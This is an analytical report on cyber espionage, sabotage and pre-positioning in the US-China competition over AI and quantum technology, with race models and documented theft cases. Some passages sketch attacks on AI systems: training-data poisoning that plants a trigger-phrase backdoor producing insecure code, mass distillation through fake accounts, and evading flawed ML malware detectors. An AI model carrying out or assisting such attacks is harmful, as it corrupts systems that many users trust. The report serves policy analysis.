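# Cyber attacks in the great-power competition over AI and quantum technology

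## What are the great powers competing for, and what counts as an attack on it?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and the first practical quantum machines. A state can try to gain on its rival by funding its own laboratories. It can also steal, copy, disable or secretly alter the rival's systems. Most of these operations run through computer networks, and each government accuses the other of carrying them out.

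Officials in Washington describe the competition as a contest for national power. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. Andres (2020), in *Emerging Critical Information Technology and Great Power Competition*, argued that control of information had replaced control of industry as the basis of a great power's strength, and that AI, quantum computing and 5G mobile networks would decide who has that control. These are American views, and some Americans are less certain. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, drew on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom felt able to predict how AI would change relations between states. They judged that, as of February 2026, nobody had yet used the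 output of AI models to fundamentally change what makes a nation powerful.

### The parts of a frontier AI programme

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The final numbers are the model weights. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a growing share of recent progress comes from this refinement and from letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer.

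All of this runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs devoted to AI. They also estimate that the largest current models took over ten billion times as much computing as the largest models of 2010. A rival might be able to disable a data centre over a network, though it could not steal one that way.

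A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model without having paid to train it.

Training data, the documents and worked examples from which a model learns, can also be copied, and an outsider may be able to secretly add material to it. Another asset is algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. A few pages of notes on why one training method failed and another worked could save a competitor months. The staff are therefore part of the programme too, since they carry much of the know-how and hold the passwords to everything else.

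### Quantum technology and the encryption it threatens

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of single particles, or of circuits that behave like them, to do things ordinary electronics cannot. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and its programs make wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce. This is far faster than any known ordinary method for a few kinds of problem, but does not help with most. Quantum communication sends secret keys as single particles of light, which an eavesdropper cannot measure without leaving traces. Quantum sensing uses atoms to measure time, gravity or magnetic fields very precisely, which has military uses such as navigation without satellites.

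Computing matters most here because of public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret while others listen in. Each user has a public key to publish and a private key to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. In RSA, a widely used version, the owner picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* together with a number *e*. A sender turns a message *m* into *c* = *m*^*e* mod *N*, the remainder after dividing *m*^*e* by *N*. The owner recovers the message as *m* = *c*^*d* mod *N*, and finding *d* requires knowing *p* and *q*. Multiplying two primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers split a 600-digit *N* back into its primes in a practical amount of time.

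In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. For *N* = 15, the method can use the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, whose neighbours are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, and these are the factors of 15. For a 600-digit *N* the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to trace, but a quantum computer can find its length from an interference pattern. A variant of the method breaks the other public-key systems in common use, which are built on elliptic curves.

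A quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the keys used in practice would let its owner read a rival's intercepted traffic and forge the digital signatures that computers use to recognise genuine software updates. AI developers depend on both encryption and signatures for protection. Experts disagree about when such a machine will exist, and engineers are already replacing the vulnerable systems with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but is designed to withstand attacks by quantum ones.

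### Who is ahead

The United States leads in AI, though the size of its lead depends a good deal on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, published a new version of its index of model capability on October 27, 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored highest with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, the best result for an open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, as Moonshot planned to do with this one. In the previous version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 3 points, not 12. The new version has harder tasks and keeps more of them private, so the gap is wider partly because the test changed. In November, Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Artificial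 Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

Time is perhaps a more useful unit, since a thief or a copier is trying to save time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. It estimated an ability score for each model from which test questions the model got right. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model looked level with American ones only two months old. CAISI belongs to one of the competitors, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. Its estimate also fits with a longer series from the research group Epoch AI, in which Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from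 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four.

Other figures make the race look nearly level. Business Today (2026) reported a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the gap in October at around 3%. Percentages like these are easy to misread. On Arena, a site where users vote blind between two models' answers, the top model in mid-November had 1527 points and the best Chinese model, in 22nd place, had 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site. That difference is under 3%, but the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. By the usual formula for these ratings, voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Most people would hardly notice who is ahead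 on everyday questions, but they probably would on long programming jobs and scientific work, which is where a government would look for an advantage.

AI development is also more concentrated in the United States than in China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. An attacker trying to set back a country's AI development would therefore have far fewer targets in the United States. Several of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so there is little reason to steal them.

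Progress in quantum computing is harder to measure. The number of qubits in a machine is a poor guide, because qubits make errors constantly and a code-breaking machine would have to spread each unit of information over a group of them to correct errors as it ran. A better measure is how far the error rate falls each time that group is enlarged by one step. On Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, it fell by a factor of about 2.1 per step. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a factor of about 1.4 on its Zuchongzhi 3.2 chip in December 2025. On this measure the United States was ahead by a year or somewhat more, though both results predate 2026 and cover only one way of building the machines. Quantum sensing has no comparable measure, but in quantum communication China has the stronger record, with a dedicated satellite launched in 2016 and a fibre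 link of some 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai.

### Four kinds of operation

People use "cyber attack" for operations with quite different aims, and the aim affects what the victim loses and how a government might reasonably respond.

Cyber espionage means breaking into computer systems to copy information without disrupting the systems. Suppose an intelligence service sends an engineer at an AI developer a fake job offer with an infected file attached. The service then uses the engineer's login to reach the servers that hold the model's weights, and copies them out over several weeks in pieces small enough to pass for normal traffic. The model keeps working as before, which is one reason the theft might go unnoticed.

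A company can copy some of a model's abilities through its public interface, without breaking in. The usual technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A rival company might open twenty thousand accounts under false names, put ten million programming questions to the developer's model, and train its own model on the replies. It would not get the weights and would gain only part of the original's skill, but at a small fraction of what that skill cost to develop. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The two sides have every reason to disagree about whether it is theft, a breach of the terms of service or hard-nosed competition.

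Sabotage is an operation meant to disable, delay or corrupt a rival's system. Hackers might tamper with a data centre's cooling controls so that chips overheat and a training run keeps failing, while the engineers look for a fault in their own code. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software found in the centrifuges of Iran's Natanz nuclear plant in 2010. Sabotage can also leave the system running. An attacker might plant documents in a model's training data (data poisoning) so that the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears, then writes insecure code. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Andres points out that attacking infrastructure through software is less dependable than bombing it, but cheaper and easier to keep below the level that would provoke a violent response.

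Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime in order to disrupt them later. A military hacking unit might install a dormant program in the system that sends updates to an AI developer's servers, and leave it there for two years in case of a war over Taiwan. US officials have repeatedly warned that China and Russia have this kind of access to American power and communications networks, which the Chinese and Russian governments deny.

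The categories describe an attacker's purpose, which an investigator cannot find on a hard drive. An intruder who can read a model's weights file can often change it too, so a developer who discovers an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether they came to copy the weights, corrupt them, or keep access for later use.

### When an attack becomes a large-scale AI compromise

Most intrusions, even into AI companies, have no strategic importance. An attack is a large-scale AI compromise if it steals, alters or disables an AI system and, in doing so, affects a state's leading AI capability or very many users at once. The theft of a frontier model's weights by a rival government would qualify, and so would a backdoor in a model that much of the world relies on. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users at the start of 2026, so a change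 to one widely used model could reach many people within hours.

An ordinary data breach exposes records such as names, card numbers and private conversations. It can hurt millions of people, but the company can tell them, cancel the cards and reset the passwords, and its product is unchanged. A developer cannot cancel model weights that sit on a rival's computers, and if a model has been altered, its users go on trusting it. If hackers took a year of customers' chats from an AI company, that would be a very bad data breach. If they used one administrator's stolen password to take the company's best unreleased model, that would be a large-scale AI compromise, even though almost no records would be lost.

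The definition is imprecise. It gives no figure for "very many users", and it is unclear how it applies to distillation. Copying a few thousand answers clearly falls outside it, but a campaign that gave a rival most of a frontier model's ability would be hard to exclude just because nobody broke in.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for instance by keeping an AI model's weights on machines with no internet connection. Deterrence by punishment does so by threatening retaliation, such as sanctions or a cyber attack.

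## Why does a technology race make attacks on a rival more attractive?

A government that is thinking about hacking a rival's AI programme has to weigh what it might gain against the cost of the operation and what the rival might do in return. In simple terms, an attack is worth making if

*p* × *V* > *k* + *a* × *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, and *V* is the value of success to the attacker. The cost of the operation is *k*, the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker is *a*, and the harm the punishment would do to the attacker is *R*.

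In a hypothetical case, a state wants to steal a frontier model that would be worth $10 billion to it. The operation costs $50 million and has a 10% chance of working. There is a 30% chance that the victim will catch the state and punish it, at a cost to the state of $1 billion. The expected gain is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion. The expected cost is $50 million plus 0.3 × $1 billion, or $350 million, so the attack is worth making.

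Suppose the race gets closer and the same model becomes worth $20 billion. The expected gain doubles to $2 billion, while the expected cost stays at $350 million. This state would have attacked anyway, so the change matters mostly for operations that were not worth trying before. At $10 billion, an attack needs a 3.5% chance of success to break even, and at $20 billion it needs only 1.75%. The most the state should be willing to spend on an attack with a one in ten chance of success also rises, from $700 million to $1.7 billion. Better-protected targets and slower, more expensive methods therefore become worthwhile.

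Nobody can put a reliable dollar value on a lead in AI, and governments don't usually base decisions on averages. The terms also affect each other, since a more valuable theft would probably provoke a harsher response. But if *R* doubled along with *V*, the expected cost would be only $650 million against an expected gain of $2 billion. A race raises *V*, while deterrence has to work by changing *p*, *a* or *R*.

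### What raises the value of an attack

Stealing a model avoids the cost of developing one, and that saving may be growing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up. If that argument is right, each new generation of models costs more to develop, and stealing one saves more.

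A lead might also grow by itself, because AI does a growing share of AI research. Suppose, in another invented example, that a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and that each generation speeds up research enough to cut the next one's development time by a quarter. The next three generations take nine months, just under seven, and about five. A rival that stays six months behind is half a generation behind at first and more than a generation behind by the fourth. Some strategists expect such a process to end in a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make world domination possible. Anyone who believes this will put a very high value on closing the gap early.

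Export controls give China another reason to steal. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A training method that halves the computing a model needs is therefore worth more to a Chinese developer that cannot legally buy the best chips than to an American one that could buy twice as many instead. Stolen weights would save the Chinese developer a whole training run, but it would still need chips to run the model, and a shortage would limit how many people could use it. So the controls probably raise the value of stolen methods more than that of stolen weights. They also make sabotaging Chinese hardware more worthwhile for the United States, since China would struggle to replace the chips.

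It is hard to say how much theft the controls have caused. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, describes leaked files in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) tracked a vast campaign of intrusions that it attributed to China. The campaign was under way by the mid-2000s, long before any controls on AI chips. China's government denies hacking of this kind. If the NSA was right, the controls have added a motive to several that already existed.

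These motives mostly favour theft, while fear of what a rival would do with its lead motivates sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes the arrangement of mutual sabotage threats known as MAIM, predicts that states will begin with espionage to learn what to target. They might then pressure insiders into tampering with weights or training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. On this reasoning, a government that cannot match a rival's system in time may still be able to delay it.

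*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. America's adversaries may keep pace if their spies can get in, but the project may provoke military intervention if they can't. The paper cites a war game in which the countries in second place regularly went to war with the leader. War games are weak evidence about real governments because they show what their players find plausible, but this one suggests that better protection against theft might make a frightened rival more interested in sabotage.

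### What leaders and laggards stand to gain

The value of each kind of attack depends on who is ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a number ψ, which stands for the strength of the rivalry. The paper uses the formula to explain why neither side wants to pause for safety, but it works for attacks as well. Say the leader has a capability of 100, the laggard has 80, and ψ is 0.5. The gains in security are then:

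| Operation | Gain to the laggard | Gain to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Copying everything the rival has | 20 | 0 |
| Setting the rival back by 20 | 10 | 10 |

The laggard gains from both theft and sabotage. It gains more from theft at this level of rivalry (ψ), but would gain more from sabotage if ψ were above 1, which roughly means it feared domination. The leader gains only from sabotage, and theft by the laggard hurts it. When theft raises the laggard from 80 to 100, the leader's security falls by 10.

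The leader in a technology can still find something worth stealing from a laggard, because real programmes differ in more than one way. For example, the laggard may have developed a clever method to cope with a shortage of chips. Different countries may also lead in different technologies. China's stronger record in quantum communication gives American agencies a reason to steal from it in that field.

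A leader also has a lot to gain from watching its rival, since it needs to know how large its lead is. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use this as an example of how ignorance about a rival can lead a state to favour speed over safety. A government can also use information about its rival to decide when to attack. They cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes arming predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of its programme. A state that watches its rival closely may therefore relax for years and then suddenly become alarmed.

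### The cybersecurity dilemma

Watching a rival usually means breaking into its networks, and the rival cannot easily tell why an intruder is there. Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. It is a version of the security dilemma in international relations, in which what one state does to protect itself looks threatening to others, who respond in ways that make everyone less safe.

A damaging cyber attack usually has to fit a particular target, whereas a state can build a missile at home and decide later where to aim it. The attacker needs to get into the target system early, study it and perhaps test the attack code on a replica. A state that only wants the option of attacking in a future crisis therefore has to intrude now.

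States also hack rivals for defensive reasons. According to the leaked files, the NSA broke into five computers used by a group of Chinese hackers to learn more about the group. It found the group's tools and a list of future targets, including White House officials and employees of defence contractors. The NSA used such information to block later intrusions, including one aimed at four senior American military leaders.

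Every intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose. Buchanan compares defensive hacking to stationing troops in a neighbour's territory to watch for an invasion. The neighbour would treat the troops' arrival as an invasion. Hacking is less provocative because all states spy and know that others do. But access gained for spying can also be used to do damage. The software that wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and the film studio Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had.

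Spying on a rival's AI developers can lead to further attacks even if neither side wants a fight. Suppose an American agency breaks into a Chinese AI developer just to learn how close it is to a new model, and the developer finds the intruder while a training run is going badly. The Chinese government could reasonably suspect sabotage, and it would now have more reason to break into American networks, whether to retaliate or to find out what the United States plans next.

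It is less clear how many such misunderstandings have led to anything serious. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a later article by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, looked at whether preparations for cyber attacks could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a war. Some scholars think a state might use force if it discovered an intruder, while others have found little evidence of such effects. Governments have been finding each other's hackers for over twenty years, mostly without violence, so the dilemma is probably more useful for explaining why intrusions multiply than for predicting wars.

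AI could make the dilemma worse. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Wyatt Hoffman (2021) argues that machine learning could give states more reason to break into a rival's networks early. Machine learning systems have flaws that engineers cannot simply patch. A system that learned to recognise malicious software might, for example, ignore any file that contains a certain piece of harmless code. An attacker who knows about the flaw can get past the system, and the best time to find or create it is while the rival is still developing the system. Defenders have a similar incentive, because fixing a system against one kind of deception tends to leave it open to another, and they may need to break into the attacker's network to learn which kind to expect. CSET describes this as a speculative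 forecast, and it applies only to states that rely heavily on machine learning for their defences.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of one attacker and one defender, who each decide how much to invest in AI. When the defender installs more AI, the attacker's AI has more defences to wear down, so each extra dollar the attacker puts into AI brings a higher return. AI defences can still lower the chance of a successful attack, but the result suggests that the attacker will respond by spending more.

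Andres, who sees control of information as the basis of national power, described a loop in which better information technology helps a state steal secrets, and the stolen secrets help it build better technology. A successful theft raises *p* in the inequality for the next one, so part of its value lies in the later attacks it makes possible. The loop can break when a victim discovers a theft, because the victim usually improves its security and the thief may lose access that took years to build.

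### What race models suggest about spying and caution

Researchers have built simple mathematical models of technology races, mostly to study how much competitors will neglect safety to win. The models are relevant to cyber attacks because spying changes what competitors know about each other and theft changes the size of the lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

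With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own; 33% if each knows only its own; and 42% if each knows both. More information makes this race more dangerous because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to reduce safety to stay ahead. If the gap in capability is Δ, the runner-up can win only by making its AI less safe than the leader's by more than Δ. This stops being worthwhile once the leader has lowered its own safety to Δ/*e*, so the leader settles there.

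This model does not include theft, but its formula suggests what theft might do. At full enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the runner-up steals enough to cut the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. The same formula implies that a leader could make the race safer by sabotaging its rival, provided the rival does not retaliate.

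Knowing each other's capabilities can reduce the risk when the teams are less hostile. With μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model by letting luck affect who wins, and they call the importance of a lead "decisiveness". In their formula, a state that is ahead by half a point wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% when it is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer unless decisiveness is high. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety.

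Governments' belief that a small lead would decide the whole competition raises *V*. A race in which a small lead is decisive is also the kind in which rivals' knowing more about each other does the most harm.

Openness matters more in newer models, in which competitors can change their speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe. If the risk is high enough, a firm in the lead will pause out of self-interest until safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might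 also apply to the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to quit.

In these models, both countries would benefit if spies could show that a rival really had slowed down. Theft is harder to defend. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off deploying it unless it catches up with the leader. Stealing the leader's technology is a quick way to catch up, so theft could lead such a state to deploy. But an agency that breaks in to check on a rival's progress will often be able to take the technology too.

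### Why the incentive may be weaker than it looks

Stolen technology can be hard to use. Someone who steals the plans of a jet engine still lacks the skills of the people who build it, and much of what AI developers know is also not written down. In the base example, the theft is worthwhile only if the thief can use at least 35% of the model's value. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it.

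The objection that stolen technology is hard to absorb is stronger for algorithmic insights than for model weights, which run unmodified on suitable computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a thief needs some skill to run and improve a stolen model, but point out that AI systems may increasingly supply that skill. Difficulty in absorbing technology also does not discourage sabotage.

Leads may also be too short to be worth much. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, but the eight-month gap that CAISI estimates is still not long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage might require a very large lead. If AI improves in many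 small steps, a state at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. If *V* in the base example fell from $10 billion to $3 billion, the expected gain would be $300 million and the attack would no longer pay.

I find this the most serious of the objections, but it has a weakness.

Leads are short partly because rivals copy each other, so they might last longer if copying were prevented. Governments also act on what they believe a lead is worth. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Officials who think this way will not use a low value for *V*, even if the sceptics are right.

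Trade gives both countries something to lose from an attack. American technology companies sell to Chinese customers and depend on Chinese factories and minerals, and China's exporters need foreign buyers. An attack that crippled a large AI company could hurt the attacker's own economy whether or not anyone identified the attacker, so this cost is added to the right-hand side of the inequality without being multiplied by *a*. If it came to $1 billion, the expected cost in the base example would be $1.35 billion and the attack would not be worth making. Trade restrains theft less than sabotage, because theft leaves the victim's business running. The intrusions that the NSA tracked in the 2000s took place while trade between the two countries was growing quickly. Export controls also reduce the trade that is supposed to discourage attacks.

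The most far-reaching objection is that racing itself is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it goes against a country's own interests. They start with the usual case for racing, set out as a table of payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters, and revise it twice.

| What the two states do | Usual case for racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
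|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. One revision to this case accounts for dangers such as losing control of AI, preventive war and nuclear instability. A second accounts for the difficulty of getting far enough ahead, partly because a leader will struggle to turn a lead into domination if rivals can steal its AI model or disrupt its data centres. With both revisions, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

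A state still does better by racing if its rival races, scoring 1 instead of 0, so on these numbers racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they argue that such certainty is unrealistic, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that cooperation has further benefits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and includes a "winner's advantage" that ranges from 0 (coming first brings nothing extra) to 1 (the winner takes everything).

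If these arguments persuaded both governments, stealing a lead would lose much of its value. If they persuaded only one, that government would still have reason to spy on its rival, and perhaps to slow it down, because the worst result in the table is to hold back while the rival races.

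## What have rival states taken from each other's AI and quantum programmes?

The material taken in known cases includes designs for AI supercomputers, technology companies' emails and millions of answers from American models. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

Only a few of these cases have gone to court, where defence lawyers could test the evidence. Many more are official allegations by governments or companies, which have investigated but also have an interest in the outcome and usually keep much of their evidence secret. The rest are press reports, often based on unnamed sources.

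### Theft by insiders

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by one engineer, Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and later raised the count to more than 1,000. They said that pasting the material into a notes program on his work laptop and saving it as PDF files helped him avoid detection. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A company with these files would still have to build the machines and train its own model.

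Ding seems to have wanted to start a business. While he was still at Google, a Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform for use in China. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to find Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires the thief to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, Reuters'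 *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to work for the government. The evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

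On September 1, Ding was sentenced to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that he was appealing against the conviction. That month, the United States also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him.

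Prosecutors therefore proved a theft but not that a state was behind it. An earlier case about memory chips ended similarly. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron, and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors said the theft was meant to benefit Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese company, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

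Prosecutors can prove a state's role in court. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal jet-engine technology. Belgian police had arrested him when he travelled to meet an engineer he hoped to recruit. Prosecutors do not appear to have proved a state's role in any public case about AI or quantum technology.

### Intrusions into companies and laboratories

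Foreign hackers rarely face trial, so the evidence about them is mostly official allegation. Google disclosed in January 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. In 2021 the US government accused China of an attack on Microsoft's email software that affected at least 30,000 American organisations, which China denied (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that hackers had been reading senior employees' email, and blamed a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The same hackers later got into some of Microsoft's source code.

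The security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, and said that many were after AI technology, according to The Washington Times (2026). GMT8 Press' *Beijing Intensifies AI-Focused Cyber Espionage as U.S.-China Technology Rivalry Deepens* gives the period as the twelve months to March 31, 2026. CrowdStrike can count only the attacks that somebody noticed and traced to a state, and it sells protection against them. Its figure is also a share of attacks, so it doesn't show how many succeeded or what the hackers took.

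Some hackers may be stealing information to sell it. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FBI traced break-ins across the US government to a private Chinese company, which it said sold stolen information to China's intelligence services. Columbia Gorge News named the company as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology and listed the Department of Energy among the victims. That department runs many of the laboratories where American scientists work on quantum computing, but the Justice Department did not say how far the hackers got. Beijing denied that it engages in hacking.

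In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chinese hackers had been inside the network of the Dutch chip maker NXP from late 2017 to early 2020, looking for chip designs. NXP said it had suffered no material damage. Also in 2023, ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, said a former employee in China had taken technical data.

Far fewer thefts from quantum laboratories are publicly known, probably in part because university physicists publish most of what they find and train students from abroad. Jian-Wei Pan, who led China's quantum satellite project, earned his doctorate in Vienna. A rival can learn a great deal from papers and former students without stealing anything. There will probably be more to steal as companies take over the engineering of large machines and publish less about it.

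### China's accusations against the United States

China's government accuses the United States of the same conduct. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center, which generates and broadcasts China's standard time. The centre belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and keeps time with atomic clocks, so its work is closely related to quantum sensing.

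The ministry said that the operation began on March 25, 2022. By its account, the NSA first stole data from staff members' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service (Fortune, 2025). The ministry said the agency then used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's internal networks, and in 2023 and 2024 tried to get into a key timing system. According to The Record, the ministry said the NSA aimed to be able to "disable and sabotage" that system. If so, the operation was preparation for sabotage as well as espionage. False time signals could disrupt communications, financial systems and power supplies.

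The ministry also said that it had "irrefutable evidence" and that the attack had failed (The Hacker News, 2025). It released no forensic samples that outsiders could check, according to Nextgov/FCW's *China accuses NSA of multi-year hack targeting its national time systems* (2025). The NSA told Nextgov/FCW that it "does not confirm nor deny allegations in the media regarding its operations". The American embassy in Beijing did not address the accusation, but called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. The official allegation has little public evidence behind it, but it is not implausible, since a national time service is an obvious target for a military intelligence agency.

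Other Chinese accusations describe something closer to industrial espionage. In December 2024, China's national cyber emergency team said that a US intelligence agency had attacked a research unit that designs advanced materials, CyberScoop reported. The hackers allegedly exploited a flaw in document-management software to reach the server that distributed software updates, then used it to infect more than 270 computers. Chinascope's *Chinese Report Reveals US Intelligence Cyberattacks on Chinese Defense Contractors* describes similar claims about universities, research institutes and defence companies. In 2022 Chinese investigators said that an NSA hacking unit had stolen more than 140 gigabytes of valuable data over several years.

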